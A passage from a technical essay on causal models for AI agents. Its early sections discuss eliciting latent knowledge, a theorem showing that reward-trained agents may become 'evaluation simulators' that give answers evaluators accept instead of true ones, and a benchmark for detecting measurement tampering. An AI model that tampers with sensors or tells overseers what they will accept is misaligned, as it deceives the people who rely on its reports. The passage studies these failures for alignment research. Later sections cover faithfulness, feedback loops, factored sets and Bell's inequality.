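The remedy assumes that a large change in features always takes many steps, but a real sandwich can arrive in one step, and a slow φ would register it late. The restriction also limits only the change in each step, so ten steps after entering the simulation, the features could have drifted all the way to A's. Choosing φ for its predictions would favour that drift. Taylor and colleagues claim only that the approach is plausible and say it needs formal and experimental work.

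With a causal network, the agent can instead use its record of its own actions. If it updates its beliefs on these as well as its readings, as in a POMDP, it can take into account that it connected itself to the simulation. It then attributes the later readings to the simulation, so they don't make a real sandwich more probable, just as the camera's report was uninformative once the agent accounted for its own picture. This doesn't require a limit on how fast features change, but the model has to include simulations as a possible cause of readings, and the designers still have to find the variable for the sandwich.

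### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the designers can't find the variable, they might train the agent to report its value. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm uses the model to find actions whose predicted futures look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering that isn't visible in the predicted images, and the problem is to get it to report that information. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

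Two versions of the apricot network show why this is hard. The predictor's version includes pictures, while the person's is the mistaken version from earlier, which omits them and so gives too much weight to the camera's reports. Somebody holds a picture of an apricot up to the camera, the camera reports an apricot, and the person asks whether there is one on the plate. A trained reporter could arrive at an answer in two ways.

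| Method | Probability of an apricot | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value of E from the predictor's network | 0.30 | No |
| Work out what the person would conclude from the camera's report | 0.95 | Yes |

If there is no picture, both methods give 0.95. A person who trains the reporter only on such cases will reward both methods equally. Adding cases with pictures helps only if the person knows about the pictures and marks the answers correctly.

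### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this difficulty as a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions and utilities. Arrows into a decision show the information available to the decision-maker, and a utility node represents what training rewards. One of their examples is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same measurements but can't see whether the sun was shining. They can't check an answer about sunshine against the truth, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

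An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. For a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, the honest answer is also the truthful one. If the developers always knew the truth, rewarding such an agent for truthful answers would therefore also reward honesty.

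The theorem concerns developers who don't. An evaluator, which may be a person or a mechanism, rewards answers that match its best guess. Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for an agent that gives the answer the evaluator will accept. This is a broader version of what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share variables, which sets aside the pointers problem, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. They also consider "robustly capable" agents, which behave optimally under every relevant change in the environment.

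Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes during training. Suppose the evaluator sees only the camera's report and trusts it, while the agent sees whether there is a picture and also sees the scale, which registers nothing.

| What the agent sees | Probability of an apricot | Probability that the evaluator accepts "apricot" | Answer with the higher expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
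| No picture | 0.04 | 0.06 | No apricot |
| Picture | 0.04 | 0.95 | Apricot |

When there is a picture, the honest answer earns a reward only 5% of the time. Every agent that maximises its reward will say "apricot", so every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The evaluator also makes mistakes when there is no picture, because the camera sometimes misfires. But the agent can't predict the misfires, so they don't change its best answer.

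Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose nobody holds up a picture during training. The agent's best guess about the plate then always matches its best guess about the evaluator's verdict, so an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator give the same answers. Their answers diverge when pictures appear later. If the training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that are equally capable in training, it may produce the simulator.

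The proof of Theorem 5.2 uses a lemma that applies beyond question answering. If two goals make the same behaviour optimal throughout training but very different behaviour optimal elsewhere, training that doesn't select among capable agents may produce one with the wrong goal. The lemma also applies to Arbital's toy problem. While the designers clip the agent's output, the same behaviour is optimal for R and E₁. Removing the clipping changes the environment so that different behaviour is optimal for each. Reward during the restricted phase therefore can't guarantee an agent that pursues E₁.

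Theorem 5.1 applies less widely because it relies on an earlier theorem that capable agents learn causal models. That theorem assumes the agent's decision doesn't affect its reward by changing the environment. This assumption is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but not for a robot that moves apricots.

### What the theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. If one of the two is dishonest, it follows almost immediately from this definition that the developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent. The more informative result is that correct feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data.

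The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't give the probability that training will produce an honest agent rather than one that simulates the evaluator. Training might nearly always produce an honest agent if predicting the evaluator's mistakes takes more computation than reporting E, but it might favour simulation if the evaluator's reasoning is simpler than the agent's model of the world.

Developers could avoid it with an evaluator who would be right in every possible environment, but they are unlikely to find one. They could also select agents on more than their behaviour. For example, they might examine an agent's internal calculations to find where it represents E, and reward answers that match that representation. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide this kind of feedback, but they don't offer a solution, and their theorem doesn't imply that such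 methods would succeed.

Economists can sometimes get honest answers without direct access to what people think. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each bidder's best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to them. As Friedl and colleagues point out, this works because the winner receives the object. Eliciting latent knowledge, however, requires an agent that also answers honestly after training, when an honest answer may bring no reward.

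### A test with measurement tampering

An early experiment, reported in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), tried to use a model's internal representations in this way. The researchers built four text datasets, each with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. The measurements are always right in the "trusted" examples, but in the "untrusted" ones they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't occur. The training data don't label these cases, which the researchers call fake positives.

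In the simplest collection, short computer programs protect or rob a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check whether something in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still pass because a rock of equal hardness remains and other lines of the program have overwritten the functions that report shine and contents.

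| Collection | Question | Training examples | Fake positives | Score for predicting the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 8% | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | 3,825 | 13% | 0.91 |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | 5,313 | 2% | 0.75 |
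| Function correctness | Is a program that passes its tests correct? | 113,560 | 4.5% | 0.80 |

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. The score in the last column is the probability that the model ranks a random example whose measurements are all positive above one whose measurements aren't all positive, so 0.5 is chance. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, and tested whether the probes could rank real positives above fake ones.

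The probe the researchers considered most promising looks for evidence of tampering. It learns to distinguish untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree from trusted ones in which they agree. The researchers then apply it to cases where every measurement is positive. The idea is that failed tampering leaves traces, as when a picture falsifies the camera's measurement but not the scale's, and that successful tampering may look similar inside the model.

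On the diamond programs, four techniques beat simple baselines such as training only on the trusted examples. Roger and colleagues describe these techniques as well short of a probe trained on the true answers in their results section, but close to it in their summary table, which is inconsistent. On the stories, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on text properties. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness.

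The low scores for predicting measurements may explain some of the failures, since a low-scoring model may lack the information that a probe needs. Another possible reason is that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the last two collections. For example, a program can fail one test and pass another because of an ordinary mistake, so disagreement between the tests isn't a sign of tampering.

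The experiment bears mainly on Arbital's first requirement, identifying the variable. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no agent was trying to evade the probes. They suggest a harder test in which reinforcement learning rewards an agent for avoiding detection. The models were also small (350 million to 7 billion parameters), so the results are a poor guide to how well the techniques would work on current systems.

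A probe can also succeed by finding a variable that happens to coincide with the right one in the test data. In a related test for unusual behaviour in language models, a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the prompt contained the name Alice or Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a harder version with many names.

A commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a LessWrong post about the work, objected that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues partly agree. They think the approach suits concrete, short-term outcomes, such as whether a power plant really generates electricity, but wouldn't detect an AI system deliberately doing poor research if people couldn't judge the intermediate results.

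*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) addresses the ambiguity more directly, with a method that learns several hypotheses that all fit the training data and encourages them to disagree confidently on some new cases. The paper reports strong performance on detecting measurement tampering. In the vault example, one hypothesis might track whether the diamond is there, and another might track whether all the measurements are positive. A person could then choose between them by examining a case where they disagree, if she can find out whether the diamond is really there.

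## What the network assumes about the environment

The earlier sections rely on the assumption that the environment has the structure of a causal Bayesian network. This assumption has several parts, and an agent can make a different kind of mistake when each part fails.

### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness, the assumption that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies, can fail in any well-heated building. Suppose a controller reads an outdoor thermometer and adjusts the heater to make up for the weather. We measure everything in degrees from its average:

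H = −O + δ and T = O + H + ε.

O is the outdoor temperature, H is the heat the heater adds, and T is the room's temperature. O has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The independent disturbances δ and ε have standard deviations of 2 and 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = δ + ε. The weather has dropped out, so O and T are independent even though O affects T directly. An agent running FCI therefore deletes the link between them. It also finds that O and T become dependent given H, so it treats H as a collider:

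O o→ H ←o T.

The arrowheads at H mean that the heater doesn't affect the room's temperature, so the agent would predict that fixing the heater's output would leave the temperature's standard deviation at about 2.2 degrees. It would actually rise to about 5.1 degrees.

Faithfulness can fail when part of the environment is designed to cancel an effect, as a heating controller is designed to cancel the weather's effect on a room. If the weather affects the room directly with strength a, and through the heater with strength bc, the two routes cancel only when a + bc = 0. The usual defence of faithfulness is that strengths picked at random have zero probability of meeting this condition. That defence doesn't apply to the heater, because an engineer chose its response to the weather so that the two routes would cancel.

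Random strengths can also cause errors, because a test on limited data can't tell a very weak dependence from none. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) generated random linear graphs with strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1. They measured how often these graphs contained dependences weaker than a chosen threshold, including those that remain after holding other variables fixed. The table gives their results for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each. The last column is the approximate number of readings needed to detect a correlation the size of the threshold four times out of five with a conventional 5% test.

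| Threshold | Graphs with at least one weaker dependence | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | 800 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | 80,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | 8 million |

One weak dependence doesn't necessarily make the whole graph wrong, and search algorithms don't run every possible test. But the proportions fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted just the dependences between linked variables, given small sets of others. Requiring every effect to have a strength of at least 0.25 in absolute value helps a great deal when the graph is a tree, with only one route between any two variables. It makes hardly any difference in graphs with many alternative routes, because large effects can still cancel.

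Some algorithms assume less and return "undecidable" in doubtful cases, so the agent learns less. Others use more information from the distribution than its independences. Ni describes one such method, LiNGAM, which can recover the whole graph if all effects are linear, the disturbances are independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes. In the building example, the most reliable remedy is to switch the controller off and see whether the room's temperature follows the weather, but this requires the agent to be able to intervene.

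### Two switches and one lamp

A stairwell lamp with a switch at each end is on exactly when the switches are in different positions, an exclusive-or relation. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, any two of the three variables are independent. FCI therefore deletes all the links, and the agent concludes that neither switch affects the lamp, although together they determine it.

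Even an experiment can miss the effect. If the agent sets one switch to "up" at random times, the lamp is still on half the time. To detect the effect, the agent has to flip one switch while the other stays put, or look at both switches together. Checking larger groups of variables takes many more tests, since twenty variables form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four.

The measure-zero argument applies here too. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues point out in *Factored Space Models* (2024), using two coins instead of switches, that these independences depend on exact probabilities. If the first switch is up 51% of the time, the second switch and the lamp become dependent (the paper names the wrong coin). But the lamp is then on 49% of the time when the second switch is up and 51% when it is down, and detecting that difference reliably takes about 20,000 readings.

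### Feedback

A thermostat inside the room creates a loop, because the temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature. A causal Bayesian network can't represent this loop directly, because its graph must be acyclic. A dynamic Bayesian network can, by having the temperature at one time step affect the heater at the next. This works if the agent takes readings faster than the effects travel round the loop. If the agent sees only the settled state, its readings reflect both effects at once.

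Suppose the settled state satisfies

T = 0.5H + ε₁ and H = −T + ε₂,

where the weather disturbance ε₁ has variance 4 and the heater disturbance ε₂ has variance 1. Solving the equations gives T = (ε₁ + 0.5ε₂)/1.5 and H = (ε₂ − ε₁)/1.5. If an agent fits a network with a single arrow from H to T, it finds that the temperature *falls* by 0.7 degrees for each extra unit of heat. It would turn the heater down to warm the room. The error arises because cold weather lowers the temperature and makes the heater work harder.

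Cyclic structural causal models keep one equation per variable but allow loops. Bongers and colleagues developed a general theory of them in 2021. An intervention on the heater replaces its equation with a chosen value of H. This leaves T = 0.5H + ε₁, which gives the correct effect of 0.5. Ni explains what an agent gives up by allowing loops.

- The equations may have no solution, or many. In a loop of two linear equations, this happens when the product of the two strengths is 1. An intervention changes the equations, so the agent has to check the remaining ones again.
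- A solution may not be a state that the system ever reaches. If the thermostat reacted three times as strongly, the equations would still have one solution. But if the heater and the room adjusted in steps, they would overshoot further each time. With smooth, continuous adjustment, the same equations do settle. Readings from the settled state alone don't determine which dynamics produced them.
- The joint distribution is no longer a product of one factor per variable given its parents. Fitting each variable to its parents by ordinary regression can therefore give the wrong strengths, as it did for the heater.
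- Ordinary d-separation can imply independences that don't hold in nonlinear loops. A replacement called σ-separation takes account of which variables belong to the same loop. Mooij and Claassen proved in 2020 that FCI remains valid for a class of cyclic models under the corresponding version of faithfulness, but its output can leave the structure of a loop undetermined.

An outside influence can be used to estimate the strength of effects inside a loop. Suppose the price of fuel affects the heater but affects the room only through the heater. The covariance of price and temperature is then 0.5 times the covariance of price and heat, so dividing the first by the second gives the effect of heat on temperature. Economists call such an influence an instrument. Ni describes a result by Sarkar and colleagues that covers linear loops with hidden common causes, provided every variable in the system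 has a known instrument of its own.

### Mechanisms that change together

The rule for interventions assumes that somebody can change one mechanism without changing the others. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that many real systems don't work this way. One of her examples is a car's carburettor, where several causal relations depend on the shape of the same chamber, so changing the chamber alters all of them.

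The apricot plate could have the same problem. Suppose somebody fits a thinner plate, which raises the scale's hit rate from 0.90 to 0.99. The thinner plate also moves the fruit out of focus, so the camera detects an apricot 60% of the time instead of 95%. If the scale registers weight and the camera detects nothing, the probability of an apricot is 0.79. An agent that updates the scale's mechanism but not the camera's would calculate 0.32.

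Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the assumption by arguing that equations represent distinct mechanisms only if each can be disrupted separately. On this view, the modeller should add a variable for the plate's thickness, with arrows to both sensors. Replacing the plate then intervenes on that variable and leaves the other mechanisms fixed. This repair works only if the agent already knows about the shared part. The reply also risks making the assumption true by definition, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying the modeller chose the wrong variables, which gives little help to an agent that has to choose its own.

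Cartwright has a related objection to the Markov condition. Suppose a factory's process works 80% of the time, and whenever it works it produces both a chemical and a pollutant. Given that the factory is running, the probability of both products is 0.8, but it would be 0.64 if they were independent given their cause. An agent that assumes the Markov condition might add an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant and predict that removing the chemical would prevent the pollution.

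The standard reply is to add a variable for whether the process worked on a given occasion, which screens the products off from each other. Cartwright answers that a cause may act by pure chance, with no such intermediate event. The standard reply seems reasonable for factories and kitchens, because one can usually find the intermediate event by looking more closely. But the added variable is also hidden, so the agent has to identify it too.

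### An unknown number of objects

A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so a person who writes one for a bowl of fruit has to decide in advance how many apricots there might be. Suppose a robot repeatedly takes an apricot from the bowl, checks it for bruises and puts it back. Its network represents one apricot, and its camera misjudges bruising 5% of the time. After ten looks, it has recorded "bruised" five times and "sound" five times.

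The agent can explain this record only by supposing that the camera made five mistakes, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000. If the bowl held one bruised apricot and one sound one, the same record would have a probability of about one in four. But the network has no state with two apricots, so the agent can't consider this explanation.

Open-universe models remove the limit. In BLOG, a language that Milch and colleagues introduced in 2005, a modeller specifies a probability distribution over the number of objects and general rules that apply to each object. Suppose a bowl is equally likely to hold one apricot or two, each apricot is bruised with probability one half, and a robot with a perfect camera looks at a randomly chosen apricot three times, possibly the same one each time. If it sees a bruised apricot every time, the probability that there is only one apricot rises from 0.5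 to 0.62. If it sees a bruised apricot twice and an unbruised one once, there must be two.

Inference becomes harder when the agent has to consider which sightings were of the same object, since ten sightings can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Probabilistic programs are more general still, because they can create objects and relations as they run. They can describe almost any process that a computer can simulate, but some never finish, so no method can guarantee an answer for all of them.

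These languages don't fix the number of apricots in advance, but a person still has to tell the agent that there are such things as apricots and bruises. They don't explain why the agent should divide the world into apricots and plates instead of, say, objects made of half an apricot and half a plate.

### Inferring the variables themselves

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that causal inference relies heavily on the assumption that somebody has already supplied the right variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason carefully from the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possible worlds and a probability for each, and counts any way of sorting the worlds into groups as a variable.

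In one of his examples, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. We can add some probabilities.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The obvious variables are digit and colour. But we could also sort the symbols into "grue" ones, which are a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" ones, which are a blue 0 or a green 1. Any two of these three variables pick out a world, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer digit and colour, but the probabilities do. Digit and colour are independent, since the probability of a green 1 is 0.12, which is the probability of a 1 (0.3) times the probability of green (0.4). Colour and grueness are dependent, because a symbol is both green and grue with probability 0.28, while independence would require 0.184.

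A factored set represents the worlds as combinations of independent factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. If the agent assumes that independent variables are orthogonal, it can work out an order:

1. Colour and grueness together determine the digit, so every factor in the digit's history is in the history of colour or of grueness.
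2. The digit and colour are independent, so their histories share no factors. The digit's whole history must therefore lie within grueness's.
3. By the same argument with digit and colour exchanged, colour's history also lies within grueness's.

Grueness therefore depends on every factor that determines colour, and on other factors too. In Garrabrant's terms, colour comes strictly before grueness. An agent that observes only colour and grueness could infer this order, whereas independence tests on a network with just those two variables couldn't determine the direction of the link between them.

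The method still needs a version of faithfulness. If the digit and colour were both fair coin tosses, all three variables would be pairwise independent. Each variable's history would then have to lie within the union of the other two histories but share nothing with either, so it would have to be empty. No factored set produces this pattern, so the method also fails on the stairwell lamp.

The search is also very large. A set of four worlds has four factorisations, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of 16 has more than 180 billion. The agent can't limit itself to these factorisations, because the worlds it can tell apart may depend on factors it can't observe. Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always decide which orderings follow from a list of independences.

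### Variables that determine one another

Factored sets also handle deterministic relations, which graphs handle poorly. Suppose a robot reads several thermometers, calculates their average and sends the result to a display that adds some error. If we know the average, the separate readings don't help us predict what the display shows. The average doesn't help either if we already know the readings, because we could calculate it from them. An algorithm that deletes a link whenever it finds an independence will therefore delete the display's links to both the average and the readings, leaving it unconnected to the thermometers.

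No acyclic graph over these variables fits, because under d-separation the two independences would together imply that the display is independent of the readings and the average combined, which is false. An agent with a camera will often have this problem, since a useful model might include both the pixels and the position of an apricot, and the position may be a function of the pixels.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace d-separation with *structural independence*. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Conditioning can make factors depend on each other, so the histories have to take it into account. For example, two coin tosses are separate factors, but once we learn that they matched, either one determines the other. Each toss then has both factors in its history. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent, with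 or without conditioning, exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. This extends the corresponding theorem about d-separation to functions of the variables in a graph.

One can convert any causal Bayesian network over finitely many discrete variables into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. The apricot network gets eight factors: one each for the apricot and the picture, four for the camera and two for the scale. These match the eight numbers the graph needs.

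The extra generality brings limitations. The theorem covers only finite spaces. Every distribution fits a trivial model with a single factor, so finding a model that fits means little by itself. Histories provide a counterpart to ancestry but not to direct causation, which a network's rule for interventions relies on.

### An agent inside its environment

The notation do(X=x) represents an action as coming from outside the graph. But a real agent is part of the world it models, and other parts of that world may respond to how it makes decisions.

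Suppose a prankster knows the agent's program and always holds up a picture of an apricot if the agent trusts the camera, but never does if the agent checks the scale before believing the camera. The correct probability of an apricot after a report is then 0.30 for an agent that trusts the camera and 0.95 for one that checks. An agent that still assumes pictures appear 10% of the time would calculate 0.78 in both cases.

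Garrabrant's theory gives a condition for when an agent can take an observation at face value. The agent's choice and the observed event are both variables on the same set of worlds, so neither has to come from outside. The agent *observes* an event if two things are true:

- its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens
- if the event doesn't happen, its choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about.

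The prankster violates the first requirement, because the decision to trust the camera makes a report more likely. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment, violates the second. Somebody tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that sees tails can't ignore the heads case, because its policy for tails affects what it gets after heads. Garrabrant presents this part of the theory as speculative.

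The network can be repaired by adding a variable for the agent's decision rule, with an arrow to the picture. The agent then compares rules instead of single actions. To do this, it must model how others predict it, which includes modeling reasoning it hasn't finished. The model can't be complete, because a full description of the environment would have to include the agent and the model itself. An embedded agent therefore has to simplify, and some of its simplifications will be wrong.

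### Good predictions from wrong hidden variables

A wrong model may still predict the sensors well, but Steinhardt (2018) argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that good predictions are a poor guide to whether its hidden variables are right. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution. In that case, with enough data and under some technical conditions, choosing the parameters that predict best recovers the right ones. If no setting gives the true distribution, the best parameters depend on the range of inputs in the data. For example, fitting a straight line to y = x² gives a slope of 1 if the x values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 19 if they are spread evenly between 9 and 10. More data from the same range doesn't help, so this isn't ordinary overfitting.

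A customer's preferences exist whatever model we use, but a hidden variable labeled "preferences" may not match them. Steinhardt gives the example of a model that infers how much customers value cold drinks without data on the outdoor temperature. Suppose all customers have the same tastes and choose a cold drink 90% of the time on warm days and 20% of the time on cool days. A park kiosk makes 80% of its sales on warm days, and an office shop makes 20% of its sales on warm days. The model's data include the shop but not the weather, and it measures preference by the logarithm of the odds of choosing a cold drink.

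| Customers | Share choosing a cold drink | Preference for cold drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Park kiosk, as the model sees them | 76% | 1.15 |
| Office shop, as the model sees them | 34% | −0.66 |
| Anybody on a warm day | 90% | 2.20 |
| Anybody on a cool day | 20% | −1.39 |

The model predicts each shop's overall sales exactly, but it wrongly implies that park customers like cold drinks more than office workers do. No customer has either of the preferences it infers. In a cool week, it would predict that 76% of park customers would choose a cold drink, but only 20% would.

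One commenter on Steinhardt's post replied that a capable learner would try other models until one fitted, rather than keep fitting a line to an obvious curve. That would help here if the learner compared customers on the same day. It would then find that their choices are correlated, which is evidence of a hidden common cause. But if the records didn't include dates, the learner would have no evidence against the model. Similarly, in the example of the two cameras fooled by the same picture, the wrong model reproduced all the observable frequencies. For this reason, another commenter blamed the limits of the data instead of the model.

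Steinhardt suggests judging hidden variables by whether they lead to good predictions in many possible situations, including ones that never occurred in training. The model then has to get right any feature of a preference that would show up in one of those situations. Steinhardt acknowledges that it isn't clear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes situations that didn't happen. The statistician Ilya Shpitser objected in the comments that he didn't see how counterfactuals get around the problem, since estimating them also requires a correct model. An agent that can act can follow the suggestion more easily, because it can create some of the missing situations, for instance by selling drinks in the park on a cool day.

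### Do learned graphs pass their own tests?

Researchers can check a learned graph by testing the independences it implies. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, remark that published graphs learned from real data very rarely pass every such test, and say they couldn't find one that did. They also argue that causal sufficiency fails for most phenomena of interest, because unmeasurable outside influences act on the system. The remark about tests is an aside in a philosophical critique, and they don't report how many papers they examined or what proportion of tests the graphs failed.

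Failing at least one independence test is weaker evidence against a graph than it may seem. A graph with ten variables and ten links leaves 35 pairs unlinked, and each unlinked pair implies at least one independence. Even if the graph were exactly right, 35 separate tests at the 5% level would all pass only 17% of the time. With millions of readings, the tests detect tiny dependences, so even a graph that is accurate enough for practical purposes will fail.

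Passing the tests isn't strong evidence either. With 100 readings, a test at the 5% level misses a correlation of 0.1 about five times in six. If researchers test the graph on the data they used to learn it, the check is partly circular, because the algorithm deleted links when those same tests passed. It would be more informative to report the proportion of tests that fail on new data and the size of the unexplained dependences. Graphs like the apricot network imply no independence among the sensors, so there would be nothing to test.

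## How much generality the assumption costs

The apricot network can reproduce any joint distribution of its two sensor readings, S and W. It does so if E always equals the scale's reading and the camera responds to E at suitable rates. By this standard, assuming a causal network loses no generality, though it does by others.

### Fitting a single distribution

The joint distribution of any number of sensors can be written as a product in which each sensor is conditional on all the earlier ones, as the first section showed for four variables. A graph in which every sensor has arrows from all the earlier ones therefore fits any data. The sensors can be put in any order, so twenty sensors have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such graphs, which all fit equally well. A graph with a single hidden variable also fits any data, provided the variable has one value for each combination of readings and every sensor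 copies its own part of that value.

These models disagree about what happens when somebody sets a sensor from outside.

| Model of the two sensors | Scale registers weight if somebody forces the camera to report an apricot | Camera reports an apricot if somebody presses the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow from camera to scale | 71.5% | 36.4% |
| Arrow from scale to camera | 30.5% | 85.4% |
| Hidden variable that both sensors copy | 30.5% | 36.4% |

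The third model gives the right answers here, but its hidden variable is only a list of the readings, so a goal attached to that variable would be a sensory goal.

Passive data can't distinguish the models because each is compatible with every distribution of S and W. A graph is testable on such data only if it leaves out enough arrows to rule out some distributions.

Experiments add a restriction even when no arrow between the sensors is missing. The camera reports an apricot and the scale registers weight together 26% of the time. Forcing the camera to report an apricot changes nothing on those occasions, because it would have done so anyway. The scale must therefore register weight at least 26% of the time when an experimenter forces the report. By the same reasoning, it must register nothing at least 10% of the time. If the scale registered weight only 5% of the time in the experiment,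 no acyclic network could explain both that result and the original observations. The most likely explanation would be that the intervention affected more than the camera's report, perhaps because the experimenter lifted the plate while reaching for the camera.

### Data that no hidden variable can explain

One might expect an unrestricted hidden variable to be able to explain anything. In 1995 Judea Pearl showed that it can't, using the kind of instrument that the previous section described. Suppose the price of fuel affects whether a heater is on, the heater affects whether a room is warm, and a hidden variable U affects both the heater and the room. U can have any number of values and stand for the weather, the occupants' habits and everything else. The graph leaves out two things: price has no direct effect on the room, and price and U are independent. Then

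P(heater, room | price) = Σᵤ P(u) · P(heater | price, u) · P(room | heater, u).

Now add the probability that the heater is on and the room is warm when fuel is cheap to the probability that the heater is on and the room is cold when fuel is expensive. The probability that the heater is on is never more than 1, so we can drop that factor without making the sum smaller:

P(on, warm | cheap) + P(on, cold | expensive) ≤ Σᵤ P(u) · [P(warm | on, u) + P(cold | on, u)] = 1.

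This is one case of the *instrumental inequality*. The following invented data violate it.

| Fuel | On, warm | On, cold | Off, warm | Off, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Expensive | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The two probabilities, 0.80 and 0.60, add up to 1.40. Turning the heater on would have to make the room warm on at least 80% of days and leave it cold on at least 60% of days. Since price has nothing to do with what kind of day it is, these can't both be true.

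FCI wouldn't detect the problem, because every pair of variables in the table is dependent, with or without conditioning on the third. But the inequality shows that the model is wrong to omit at least one of the missing arrows. Perhaps people run the heater on a low setting when fuel is expensive, so price affects the room in a way that "on" and "off" don't capture. Recording the heater's exact output might fix this, but it would also remove the test, because the model places no restriction on the data when the middle variable is continuous, as Pearl conjectured and Blai Bonet proved in 2001.

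### Bell's inequality

In the heater example, adding an arrow is a reasonable repair. In quantum physics, the same kind of repair has a much higher price.

A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. An experimenter in each laboratory tosses a coin to choose the setting, which is one of two measurements labelled 0 and 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. The natural causal graph has an arrow from each setting to the result in the same laboratory, and a hidden common cause with arrows to both results. It has no arrow from either setting to the result in the other laboratory, and nothing connects the hidden cause to the coins.

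Let C(a, b) be the average product of the two results when the settings are a and b. It is 1 if the results always agree and −1 if they never do. Consider

C(0, 0) + C(0, 1) + C(1, 0) − C(1, 1).

Fix the value of the hidden cause. Let x₀ and x₁ be the average results in the first laboratory under its two settings, and let y₀ and y₁ be those in the second. The results are independent given the hidden cause and the settings, so the expression becomes

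x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

The x's lie between −1 and 1, so this is at most |y₀ + y₁| + |y₀ − y₁|. That sum is twice the larger of |y₀| and |y₁|, so it is at most 2. The average over the values of the hidden cause is therefore also at most 2.

This is a version of the inequality that the physicist John Bell discovered in 1964. Quantum mechanics predicts values of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Suppose the goal is for the two laboratories' results to disagree when both settings are 1 and agree otherwise. With a classical hidden cause, they can achieve this at most 75% of the time, but with suitable particles they can achieve it about 85% of the time. In 2015 a team in Delft measured electrons 1.3 kilometres apart in 245 trials and found a value of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. The measurements were too fast for light to carry either setting to the other laboratory in time.

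A classical network can still fit if, for example, it has an added arrow from the first setting to the second result. But neither experimenter can learn anything about the other's setting from their own results, so the network's probabilities must make the added influence cancel out in the second laboratory's results taken alone. Suppose the first result is a fair coin toss, and the second depends on that toss and both settings in whatever way gives the quantum frequencies. The second laboratory then gets +1 half the time, whatever the first setting is. If the toss instead gave +1 in 51% of trials, an experimenter using setting 1 in the second laboratory would get +1 in 50.7% of trials when the first setting was 0 and in 49.3% when it was 1. With enough trials, the first experimenter could then send a message faster than light by choosing the setting.

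Wood and Spekkens proved in 2015 that any classical causal account of these results needs fine-tuning, which means that its probabilities have to take special values to produce the observed independences. This includes accounts in which a hidden cause influences the experimenters' choices and accounts in which influences travel faster than light. The heating controller in the previous section also violated faithfulness, but an engineer had tuned it to do so, and nobody has done that here. Wood and Spekkens also found that the causal discovery algorithms they studied couldn't distinguish correlations that violate Bell's inequality from ones that satisfy it, because those algorithms use only independences.

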